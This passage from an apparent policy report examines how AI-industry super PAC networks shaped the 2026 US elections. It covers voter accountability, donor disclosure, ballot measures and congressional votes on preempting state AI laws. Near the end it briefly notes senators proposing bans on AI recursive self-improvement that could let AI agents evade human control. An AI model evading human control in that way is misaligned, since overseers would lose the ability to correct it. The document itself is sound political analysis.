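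When the new Congress convenes in early January, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks, and any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again. Democrats can block a bill that overrides state laws, but Trump can veto one that protects those laws, and overturning his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of January, within days of the swearing-in.

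## Whether voters can judge officials on AI positions they never heard

Chris Gober and the other newcomers whom the AI networks supported will cast their first votes on AI in 2027. Most people who voted for them learned nothing from the networks' ads about how they would vote on it. Political theorists distinguish authorization from accountability. Authorization is the process that gives a representative the power to act for other people. Accountability usually means those people's ability to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. In the traditional account, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, elections provide both, because voters choose a representative at one election and judge him at the next. But one can fail without the other, since voters who never approved a member's position on preemption may still be able to remove him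 for it two years later.

### What a vote authorizes

Stokes, in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), defines a mandate as the expectations politicians create in a campaign about what they will do if they win. She studied Latin American presidents from 1982 to 1996, several of whom campaigned against market reforms and then carried them out. Alberto Fujimori of Peru promised no sudden price increases, but ten days after taking office he imposed the largest in recent memory. Peruvians who had voted for him because of that promise could say exactly how he had broken it.

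By contrast, the ad led Gober's voters to expect loyalty to Trump and support for technology investment, but nothing definite about who should regulate AI. He could vote for or against preemption without breaking any promise in the ad, so the ad gave him no mandate on the question, in Stokes's sense.

Voters can't reliably infer a candidate's position on preemption from an ad that ties the candidate to Trump. Because Trump wants preemption, they could reasonably guess that Gober, whose ad called him a "Trump conservative," would support it. But Public First's ad for Celeste Maloy also relied on Trump, and she worked against his administration's proposals to stop states from regulating AI.

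Some candidates did state AI positions on their websites, but a statement creates expectations only in people who come across it.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes four legitimate forms of representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and only one of them, promissory representation, is based on keeping promises to voters. In gyroscopic representation, a member acts on his own experience and principles. In anticipatory representation, he does what he expects voters to reward at the next election, whatever he said before the last one. In surrogate representation, he acts for people outside his district. A Californian investor who helps elect a Texan is looking for something like a surrogate, and so were the people outside Manhattan who supported Alex Bores.

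Gober may turn out to be a gyroscopic representative, since he founded a firm that advised AI start-ups and could favor light rules out of conviction. Voters can authorize that kind of member too, by choosing someone whose judgment they trust. Mansbridge later argued that choosing a person who already shares the voters' aims can work better than monitoring and punishing one who doesn't. But voters need to know the person's aims to do this, and while the AI networks select candidates partly on AI, the voters who see their ads are choosing based on loyalty or resistance to Trump.

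Voters can authorize a candidate to act on issues the campaign never mentioned. Carlota Jackisch, one of the writers Stokes discusses, argues that voters can't know all the facts behind a problem, so officials need some independence. New problems also arise after voters choose, as when Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that changed the debate over AI safety, a month after the Texas primary. This defense of independence is weaker for preemption, because Congress had been fighting over it since the previous spring and it was one of the main reasons the networks existed.

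### Judging an official afterward

Stokes describes a dispute about whether voters' later judgment of a president can make up for a missing mandate. Guillermo O'Donnell argued that presidents who ignored their campaigns weren't really representing citizens, who had only handed over power. Jorge Domínguez thought lying did harm, but that democracy could correct itself because voters could vote again. Voters punished the party of the president who had misled them in the Dominican Republic and Venezuela, but re-elected the president in Argentina and Peru.

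Stokes thinks each side is partly right. A well-meaning leader may hide an unpopular policy that he believes will help people, but bad leaders can do the same, and voters who are misled may keep misunderstanding their choices. The blog Equality by Lot (2014) quotes a chapter in which she reports that fear of losing led politicians to hide their intentions. She adds that this fear doesn't show whether they were serving the public or themselves. Likewise, a candidate's silence about AI doesn't show whose interests the candidate is serving.

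Johnson and Ryu (2010) examined 78 presidential elections in 18 Latin American countries in *Repudiating or Rewarding Neoliberalism?* They found that voters punished a bad economy and rewarded a good one more strongly after a broken promise.

Judging officials on AI depends more on knowing what they did than on living with the results of their policies. Few people would notice the immediate effects of preempting a state's AI safety law. If a serious accident happened later, voters would have to work out whether the preempted law could have prevented it.

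Voters can punish an official for an act only if the official acted on the record, voters learn of it, they care enough to change their votes, and a rival offers something different.

### Votes on the record

Votes in Congress have given voters little basis for judging members on preemption of state AI laws. The clearest House vote on preemption came in May 2025, on a budget bill that also covered taxes and health care, so a Republican who voted for it could say he wanted the tax cuts. The Senate held a separate vote on the moratorium, but some of the 99 senators who voted to remove it had wanted it. A member can also push for preemption in private meetings for a whole term without casting a vote on it.

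State legislators in California, New York and Illinois have clearer records because they voted on AI safety laws. But their voters seem to pay little attention to such votes. Rogers (2017), in *Electoral Accountability for State Legislative Roll Calls and Ideological Representation*, studied 30 roll-call votes in 11 states and found that voters rewarded or punished legislators for only four of them. Voters also didn't meaningfully punish legislators whose general ideology was out of line with their districts.

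In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public*, Rogers says his later book finds some accountability, but "there's just not very much of it". He blames political elites as well as voters. State legislators have cast more useful votes on AI than members of Congress have, but this weak accountability gives them less reason to fear the electoral consequences.

### Voters who find out

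The evidence on Congress is more encouraging. In *Congressional Representation* (2022), Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki combined 44 House votes from 2006 to 2018 with surveys that asked people whether they supported each bill and how they thought their own representative had voted. On the average bill, 43 percent were right about the vote, 19 percent were wrong, and about two in five weren't sure. By comparison, 73 percent knew their representative's party.

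People also seemed to act on this knowledge. Among constituents who shared a representative, party and ideology, those who agreed with all of the representative's votes were about 10 percentage points more likely to support re-election than those who agreed with half.

These results are probably close to a best case. The bills dealt with subjects such as health care, war and taxes, and Congressional Quarterly or the Washington Post had listed them as key votes. The survey questions also described what each bill did. Voters would find an AI provision inside a budget bill much harder to follow.

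Local news can help voters judge their representatives. Snyder and Strömberg's 2010 study of press coverage and accountability compared congressional districts by how well they matched newspaper markets. A newspaper has more reason to cover a representative if most of its readers live in that representative's district. Where the match was poor, newspapers covered the representative less, and residents were less likely to remember the representative's name. Representatives from these districts also appeared at fewer congressional hearings and were less likely to vote against their party.

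That last result matters for preemption, which divides Republicans. A Republican whose constituents rarely read about him has less to gain from defying party leaders to protect a popular state law. The study covered the 1990s and early 2000s, and local newspapers have shrunk a lot since.

AI companies can track officials' work on AI bills without relying on news coverage, because their lobbyists can follow a draft through private negotiations that voters never hear about. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to a count by the reform group Issue One that Michigan Public reports.

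### Voters who care

In 2026 most voters told pollsters they wanted stricter AI rules, but they prioritized other issues, above all the economy. Axios reported in July that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone". The 71 percent who told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails could still vote for those candidates' opponents because of taxes.

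To judge a member on an AI vote, a voter must both know about the vote and care about AI, so the table multiplies the shares of voters who do each. This assumes that knowing and caring are unrelated. The table uses the earlier example of 700 voters who want strict AI rules and 300 who want light ones, but now only some of them know their member voted for light rules. The 43 percent comes from Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, and the other shares are invented.

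| Know how the member voted | Vote on AI | Votes lost | Votes gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 43% | 5% | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 43% | 25% | 75 | 32 | 43 |

People who care about AI are more likely to find out about the vote, so the loss is probably larger than the second and third rows show.

Surveys can also overstate how much voters judge officials by their positions. Someone who likes her representative may assume that he agrees with her, or may adopt his opinion. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their opinion on a policy or their preference for a candidate came first. When a campaign made a policy prominent, voters seldom switched to the candidate who shared their earlier opinion, and more often adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

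Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki accept that this happens but argue that people also respond to what a representative does. In 2009 they told randomly chosen people how their representative had really voted on two major bills. In 2018 they showed people randomly assigned votes by their representative on four bills, and explained afterward that the information might be false. Learning of a vote they agreed with raised people's approval by about 10 points in the first experiment and 9 in the second. In 2009, people who already knew how their representative had voted didn't react, as one would expect if new information caused the change.

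Nickerson (2019) reports a similar survey experiment, in which people changed how they rated their member of Congress after learning how often the member's votes matched their own preferences. These experiments measured opinions soon after people got the information, without months of competing ads, so they provide little evidence about how many votes would change in November.

The process Lenz describes seems especially likely with preemption, because many people have no settled opinion about whether Congress or the states should regulate AI developers. A Republican who trusts Gober and Trump could easily accept their arguments for one national rule, even if she told a pollster that she wants AI guardrails.

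Even if voters know and care about an official's position, he can lose little support overall because some constituents will agree with him. In Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's example, a member's vote on a bill raises his support by 20 points among constituents who agree with it and lowers it by 20 points among those who disagree. A member who sides with a 60–40 majority gains a net 4 points in the election margin, while one who sides with a 70–30 majority gains 8. Opposing AI rules might therefore be riskier than opposing the average bill if they ever became as prominent as health care.

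### How data centers became an election issue

Data centers became prominent much faster than AI safety did. An NPR analysis of AdImpact data, in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), found more than $45 million in ads mentioning them in races for governor, House and Senate. Mentions rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August. Over $22 million of the spending supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats.

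The ads usually linked data centers to electricity bills. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of Americans were concerned that data centers would raise electricity costs, and two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. People see their electricity bills every month, and a proposal for a nearby site gives them a specific decision to fight. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, told NPR that the issue also suits both parties, since Democrats can talk about the environment and Republicans can oppose big corporations.

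Polls about concern don't show how people vote. Ad spending is a better clue, because campaigns generally pay for ads on subjects they expect to win votes. But $45 million is a small part of the billions of dollars that campaigns and outside groups spend on ads in a midterm year.

Politicians responded, including Jon Husted, who had championed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor. As a senator facing an election, he introduced a bill to protect customers from the higher electricity rates that data centers can cause, but he still lost to Sherrod Brown. Although he denied that the bill was much of a shift, it looks like anticipatory representation, and he had made no earlier promise to regulate data centers.

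AI safety might become important to voters in a similar way after an accident that people could trace to a particular company. Until then, the possible harms are less visible than an electricity bill, and opponents have less to show in an ad.

### What a position on data centers leaves out

Voters who know a candidate's position on data centers may still not know the candidate's positions on the rest of AI policy. About $32 million of the spending NPR counted was in races for governor, including $12.8 million in Georgia, compared with $8 million for the House and $5.3 million for the Senate. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting new data centers. Congress does, however, decide on preemption.

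The White House's framework would override state laws on AI development but let states decide where companies build data centers. A member of Congress could therefore oppose every data center in his district and vote for the framework without contradicting himself. Another might welcome data centers for the jobs and still want independent audits of the most capable models.

In Florida, for example, a committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor, spent more than $2.5 million on an ad promising to protect families from data centers that raise their utility bills. Similar ads in Kansas supported Ty Masterson, a Republican. Leading the Future supported both men, and Public First also supported Donalds. Someone who heard that Donalds would stand up to data centers couldn't have known which network was right about his view of preemption.

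Data centers could also become a proxy issue. A network that wants preemption could pay for an ad about electricity bills, and the ad might persuade voters that the network's candidate was tough on the AI industry.

### A rival who differs

Manhattan Democrats had little choice on AI because Bores and Micah Lasher had both sponsored the RAISE Act. Utah Republicans had more of a choice between Maloy and Phil Lyman.

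In a safe seat, the general election rarely holds an official accountable for AI positions that voters never heard. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki compared people who perceived high agreement with their representative on the bills with people who perceived low agreement. The two groups' vote margins differed by 62 points among independents and people unsure of the representative's party, by 47 points among people from the opposing party, and by only 22 points among people from the representative's own party. These simple comparisons overstate the effect of the bills themselves, but the pattern makes sense, because a Republican who dislikes Gober's AI votes would have to give up everything else she wants from a Republican to vote for a Democrat.

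Voters can switch candidates much more easily in a primary, provided that someone runs against the incumbent. Incumbents often have no serious opponent in their own party, and a challenger who does run may prefer to talk about immigration rather than AI.

### The case that voters keep some control

R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress can fear voters who aren't paying attention yet. A legislator considers what people might think if an opponent told them about a vote, and avoids acts that would look bad in an ad. This can work even if few voters follow AI policy, as long as someone else is watching and has a reason to tell them.

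Some groups have a reason to tell voters about officials' positions on AI. Tomorrow Together planned its ads about the AI moratorium about 17 months after the House vote, and Lori Trahan's draft drew critical ads in her home state. Neither campaign required most voters to have already heard of preemption.

A small group that votes on one issue can also have more influence than its size suggests. In a 2006 study of environmental policy, List and Sturm looked at governors whom term limits barred from running again. These governors had no re-election to protect, so a change in their policies suggests that voters had been influencing them. They spent less on the environment than before in states with many members of environmental groups, and more in states with few.

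The environment was seldom the main issue in elections for governor, so this is good evidence that accountability can work on a secondary issue. People who care deeply about AI safety, or who have jobs or investments in the industry, could have a similar effect in a close race. The governors were apparently trying to please whichever voters would switch sides over the issue, so the study isn't evidence that officials will follow the majority.

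The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older meaning of accountability, in which representatives explain what they have done and why. Fellow legislators on a committee can also demand reasons for a vote on preemption, even if voters don't. They can reject a claim that the public endorsed the policy, since a winner whose ads never mentioned AI can't cite the election as evidence. But they can't accuse a member of breaking a promise he never made, and members who want help from the same network may not press hard.

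### The case that they don't

Elections may influence policy mainly through who wins, and much less through the winner's fear of losing later. To measure both effects, Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, according to the draft by Matsusaka (2024). When their own preferences conflicted with the majority's, they followed the majority only 29 percent of the time.

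Laws that face a referendum are more likely than others to be unpopular, so legislators probably agree with their districts more often on ordinary bills. Still, if most legislators vote according to their own preferences, the choice of candidate matters more than the threat of punishment by voters. Proxy-issue campaigning harms that choice because it influences which candidate wins without helping voters compare the candidates on AI. This is equally true when Public First helps elect someone who wants strict rules.

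The people who are supposed to expose an official also have reasons to stay quiet. A challenger who attacks an AI network's ally may bring the network into the race, as Democratic consultants warned in September. Arnold's argument depends on legislators expecting someone to speak up, so a credible threat against critics would weaken it.

Punishment can also come too late. If Congress overrides state AI laws in 2027, the voters in one district can remove one of 435 House members in 2028. They can't restore their state's law without new majorities in both chambers and a president willing to sign a repeal. The presidents Stokes studied were easier to hold responsible, because one person led the government and voters could replace him directly.

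Voters seem to have less control over preemption than over data centers, where people have noticed a cost and candidates in both parties have responded. A separate House vote on preemption would make it much easier for voters to judge their representatives on the issue, because it would give challengers a simple fact to put in an ad. If the House holds one in 2027, Texas Republicans could judge Gober on it in their next primary, in March 2028. But they would need a challenger willing to bring it up, and Leading the Future could advertise for Gober again.

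## Ways to bring a hidden position into the open

A challenger who wanted to make AI an issue against Gober in 2028 would have to explain who paid for the ads supporting him and what those funders wanted. Campaign reformers have proposed several ways to make that easier. Most would give voters more information about sponsors, which works best when voters can tell from a sponsor's name what it wants. They can't tell that from the names of the AI networks or most of their donors.

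### Naming the people who paid

Some of the best evidence for disclosure comes from California's November 1988 vote on five competing car insurance initiatives. Insurers spent more than $60 million on the campaign. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what they knew and how they had voted. Those who knew little about what the measures said, but knew which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like people who knew the details. People who knew neither voted differently.

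Voters could therefore learn one fact about the industry instead of doing a lot of reading. The survey's knowledge scale scored people who left questions blank too highly, so some of the "well-informed" voters may not have been. But the result fits the defeat of Proposition 188, which lost heavily after Californians learned that Philip Morris was behind it.

Researchers have also tested disclosure on candidate ads. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed people an attack ad from an unknown group and varied how much information they gave about the interests behind it. People who saw donor information supported the attacked candidate more, probably because they discounted the ad.

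Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional attack ad and varied whether its sponsor was a candidate or a group. They also varied whether the group had small or large donors, and whether people learned this from news reports or from a notice in the ad. The ad worked better when it came from an unknown group than when it came from a candidate, but disclosing the group's donors removed that advantage and left the group's ad as effective as the candidate's.

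In *Attacks without Consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which people saw the same negative ad with different sponsors. Candidates benefited most when the sponsor was an independent group. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that many voters don't connect a candidate to a group's ads.

These experiments may overstate how much disclosure would affect the AI networks' ads. They tested attack ads, while 78 percent of Leading the Future's spending supported candidates, and viewers may care less about who paid for praise. People also look at a notice more closely in an experiment than when half-watching television, where federal rules require the written notice to stay on screen for only four seconds.

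Polls from 2026 suggest that some voters would react to AI money. In the Guardrails Alliance poll, most people said that help from an AI super PAC would count against a candidate. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which a majority called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress. Other surveys ranked AI far below the economy. The results may still be compatible, because one voter can name several major factors and the exit poll question combined data centers with the rest of AI. Neither the Guardrails Alliance poll nor the exit poll shows how many votes would change if people learned who had paid for a particular ad.

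### Why "AI money" is a poor clue

A donor's name is useful to voters only if they can infer the donor's position from it. The voters Lupia studied knew the industry's position, and almost anyone could guess what Philip Morris wanted from a law on smoking. But a voter who learns only that AI money paid for an ad can't tell what the sponsor wants, because the two AI networks want different laws.

Public First accounted for nearly 40 percent of the two networks' spending on federal races, so a voter who assumed that every AI-funded ad served the side favoring lighter rules would often have been wrong. For example, a Utah Republican who wanted to protect state AI laws and so voted against the candidate backed by AI money would have voted against Celeste Maloy, who defended those laws.

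Ridout and colleagues also found that disclosure did not give groups with small donors an edge over groups with large ones. People may have trusted the ad less once they heard about donors, without working out what those donors wanted. If so, naming donors would weaken both networks' ads but wouldn't help voters pick the candidate who agrees with them on AI.

Stricter disclosure rules could require ads to state more than the buyer's name. The table shows what viewers would learn about two of the 2026 ads.

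| What the ad would have to state | Ad for Chris Gober | Ad for Celeste Maloy |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought it (current law) | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| The buyer's main donor | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
| The original donors | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Mostly unknown to the public |
| What the network wants | One national framework for AI | Stronger safeguards and a continued role for states |

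Massachusetts requires a version of the second row, but here it would only replace one bland name with another. Arizona has tried to reach the third row with Proposition 211, which voters approved in 2022. It makes large spenders in state campaigns disclose the original sources of donations over $5,000. Such a rule would have exposed Arizona Public Service in 2014. In federal races, it would reveal much more about Public First's donors than about Leading the Future's, because most of the money from Public First's donors passes through a nonprofit. The legal scholar Heather Gerken has proposed a milder rule that would require a group that keeps its donors secret to say so in the ad.

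Only the fourth row gives viewers the kind of fact that helped Californians in 1988. A law requiring it would face a serious free-speech objection, because the government would be forcing a group to describe its own aims. Officials would also have to decide which description was fair, since Leading the Future would say it wants a national framework and its critics would say it wants to block state laws. Opponents, reporters and watchdog groups can supply the description without a new law.

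### Trackers and ad libraries

Several groups tried to bring sponsors' hidden positions into the open in 2026. The Tech Oversight Project's ad library labels each sponsor with its stated positions on federal and state AI regulation. Someone who sees an ad about immigration there can quickly learn what its sponsor wants Congress to do about AI.

The advocacy group Demand Progress built AI Money Watch, which let people look up 21 races where Leading the Future had spent money and 13 candidates it had endorsed, according to Common Dreams. But the site tracked only that network, so a Utah voter who checked it would not have found the money Public First spent on Maloy and might have concluded that no AI group was involved.

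*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes a broader site that covered seven networks, 25 federal candidates and five states, and explained the policies at stake in plain language. Its author had looked for a similar site for ordinary voters and found none.

These sites can directly help only people who think to look. A voter who has just watched an ad about Trump has little reason to search for AI money, and people who do search probably care about AI already. The sites may reach more people indirectly, because reporters and rival campaigns can use them instead of reading federal filings.

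A spending record can also mislead people about what a candidate believes. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from the Bronx, received more than $982,000 in support from Leading the Future. He had introduced an AI bill that critics called too friendly to the industry. A voter would have to read the bill to judge whether the critics were right, because the spending shows only that Leading the Future favored him.

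### Questionnaires and pledges

Candidates can state their own positions in a questionnaire. The networks already question candidates in a similar way. Public First, for example, interviewed Maloy about AI before endorsing her. Voters usually don't see the answers, but if networks published them, anyone could compare what a candidate told the sponsor with what was in the ads.

The questions would have to be specific. Voters can learn little from Alex Mealer's call for uniform national regulations about how strict those regulations would be. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced AI, and freedom for states to add their own rules. Each demand would make a good yes-or-no question, and the last would probably best distinguish the two networks' allies.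 ARI's president also co-founded Public First, so a fair questionnaire would need questions from the other side too.

Candidates can still refuse to answer, and those with unpopular positions have the most reason to. Others may stay silent out of fear, like the Democrats whose consultants told them to avoid AI. Publishing a list of refusals would put some pressure on both groups, but a candidate in a safe seat may decide that silence is less risky than drawing an attack.

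A pledge to refuse AI money is simpler, but candidates can't fully deliver on it. They can return direct gifts, but a super PAC can buy ads without their permission. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress told The American Prospect that candidates who "take the money" from opponents of regulation lose credibility. That complaint is reasonable for gifts, but less so for ads a candidate never requested.

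Pledges have worked better when they carried a penalty. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran a television, radio or online ad for either of them, that candidate would donate half the ad's cost to a charity the opponent chose. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air. A similar deal would be much harder to reach in a ten-candidate primary like Gober's, because every serious candidate would have to sign. A network could also abuse the deal by buying an ad for a candidate it wanted to hurt. And voters still wouldn't learn whether the candidates would override state AI laws.

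### A separate vote on one question

A ballot measure avoids most of these problems because people vote on the policy itself. Besley and Coate argue in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) that an initiative separates a minor issue from the others that candidates bundle together, which brings policy on it closer to the majority's view.

The data center votes of November 3, 2026, fit this argument. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, most of which sought to restrict construction, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. By contrast, 25 of the first 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries.

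The comparison is imperfect because the network mostly backed candidates who were already favored, while data center measures reached the ballot in places where people had already organized. Americans also opposed the projects by 71 to 21 percent in a Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams. Still, the results would probably have been less lopsided if people could have voted against a data center only by voting for a different member of Congress.

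Ballot measures can't settle the question the two networks are fighting over. The United States has no national referendum, and federal law could preempt a state initiative on AI safety just as it could any other state law. Only about half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, and Texas and New York do not. Sponsors can also reframe a measure, as tobacco companies did in Oregon, although voters at least know which policy they are deciding.

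### Capping gifts to super PACs

Contribution limits could stop a few donors from paying for most of a network's ads, though they wouldn't directly give voters any information. The main test is Maine's $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs, which isn't in effect while the appeals court in Boston considers it.

It would take 5,000 donors giving $5,000 each to match what Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future, and more than 16,000 to match everything its super PACs raised. A network would therefore have to persuade many people that its cause was worth paying for. But Maine's law covers state elections, so it wouldn't have affected any of the 2026 races for Congress. A ruling in the law's favor would matter mostly as a precedent.

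Defenders of the cap argue that a politician can trade a favor for a large gift to a friendly super PAC just as easily as for a gift to the campaign. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such gifts. Opponents argue that people have a right to pool their money to speak, and that a cap restricts this right even when nobody has traded anything. SpeechNow was a small association, not a front for a corporation. A cap would also limit both AI networks, including whichever one a voter agrees with.

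Even a lawful cap would let a rich sponsor buy ads directly. That might be an improvement, because an ad for Gober bought by Andreessen Horowitz itself would have to name the firm rather than American Mission. But some donors would probably give to nonprofits instead, which could make the money harder to trace.

Other places have tried to limit this spending. In 2017, St. Petersburg, Florida, adopted a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs for its city elections. Campaigners in Montana have proposed withdrawing the power to spend on politics from corporations that the state charters or allows to operate there. They argue that a state doesn't have to grant corporations that power. Courts may not accept this argument, and the plan wouldn't apply to individuals such as the Brockmans. A constitutional amendment could allow all of these limits, but it would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers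 of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

### Putting legislators on the record

Members of Congress can force each other to take positions without changing any election law, because the Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote. Getting a question to the floor is harder, because party leaders control most of the schedule. In September 2026, two senators from different parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

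In the House, 218 members can bring a bill to the floor over their leaders' objections by signing a discharge petition. They did this in 2025 with a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the House then passed it 427–1. The Senate voted 99–1 against the AI moratorium. Forced votes can still leave positions hidden, because members who privately disagree can join the winning side once the outcome is clear, as Ted Cruz did on the moratorium.

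The new Democratic House could hold a vote on preemption alone in 2027. Members would reveal more about their positions if the result were in doubt and the bill had a real chance of becoming law, since a symbolic vote carries little political risk. With a recorded vote, a network would also have no single sponsor to punish.

Senators can also question the president's nominees. They could ask someone nominated to run the Justice or Commerce Department whether the department would keep using Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws. Written answers wouldn't bind the nominee, but senators could cite them later. This works only for officials who need Senate confirmation, so it doesn't reach House members, who can win their seats without explaining their AI policy.

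Committees can go further by issuing subpoenas, a power Democrats will control once Congress convenes on January 3. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised. A committee could ask the AI networks for the message tests that led them to advertise other subjects, much as Arizona's regulators used a subpoena to get the facts from Pinnacle West. The networks would have a serious free-speech argument against handing over internal strategy. An inquiry that covered only Leading the Future would also look like an attack on a political opponent.

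### Hickenlooper's letter

The most direct recent attempt to set terms on AI came in the race to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer, the leader for the past decade, after the party won its majority. On November 19, 2026, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the next leader "should have a day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

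Hickenlooper wanted the plan to support outside evaluation of AI systems, reduce cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. He proposed a select committee on AI, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had done in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Senate Democrats were then debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

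Van Hollen had already made AI central to his campaign. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that at a news conference on the day of the letter, he called for mandatory safeguards and new procedures to keep powerful companies from stalling bills indefinitely. Three days later he answered Hickenlooper in writing, promising to move bipartisan bills, create a joint committee and strengthen oversight by existing committees. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. *Van Hollen AI Plan* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that his letter contained no bill text, cost estimate or penalty.

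Schumer's side was less specific in public. A spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an ambitious agenda and would make AI a top priority. Hickok and Rotenberg were particularly worried about Schumer because he had held much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. Private meetings can help senators learn about AI and each other's views, but voters can't use what is said in them.

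Schumer won the secret ballot on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to two people cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen had the more detailed public plan on AI, but his defeat doesn't mean his colleagues rejected it. They were also choosing between generations, political styles and theories of why the party had won, so the leadership race combined many issues in one vote, as an ordinary election does.

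Only six senators had publicly committed to Van Hollen, so at least half of his votes came from senators who hadn't. Some senators kept quiet about Schumer while they negotiated for committee seats or leadership posts, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Touchberry reported in *Schumer and Van Hollen court the freshman vote* (2026) that both candidates courted incoming senators with talk of such posts. Senators can evidently set terms for a leader, but those terms may concern their own careers and may never become public.

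One advantage of the secrecy is that a network couldn't tell which senators to punish for supporting a leader with strict AI plans. But voters couldn't tell how senators voted either, so a senator who had promised them to put AI safety first could vote for either candidate without being found out.

Hickenlooper got Van Hollen to put AI commitments in writing and made both candidates' plans easier to compare. But he didn't say that his vote depended on the answers, and he didn't ask whether federal rules should override state ones. That is the main question dividing the two networks, and the ARI letter had raised it two months earlier.

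House members choose their speaker in public, which lets a small group bargain openly when the majority is narrow. In January 2023 Republicans held 222 seats, so five of them could deny Kevin McCarthy the 218 votes he needed if every member voted. He won on the 15th ballot after making several concessions. NBC projected 258 seats for Democrats, so at least 41 of them would have to hold out together to block a speaker in January 2027. A smaller group could still make demands of leaders and committee chairs, but it would have to rely on persuasion. A good demand would be a separate recorded vote on any provision that overrides state AI laws, because members and voters could easily check whether leaders had kept their promise to hold one.
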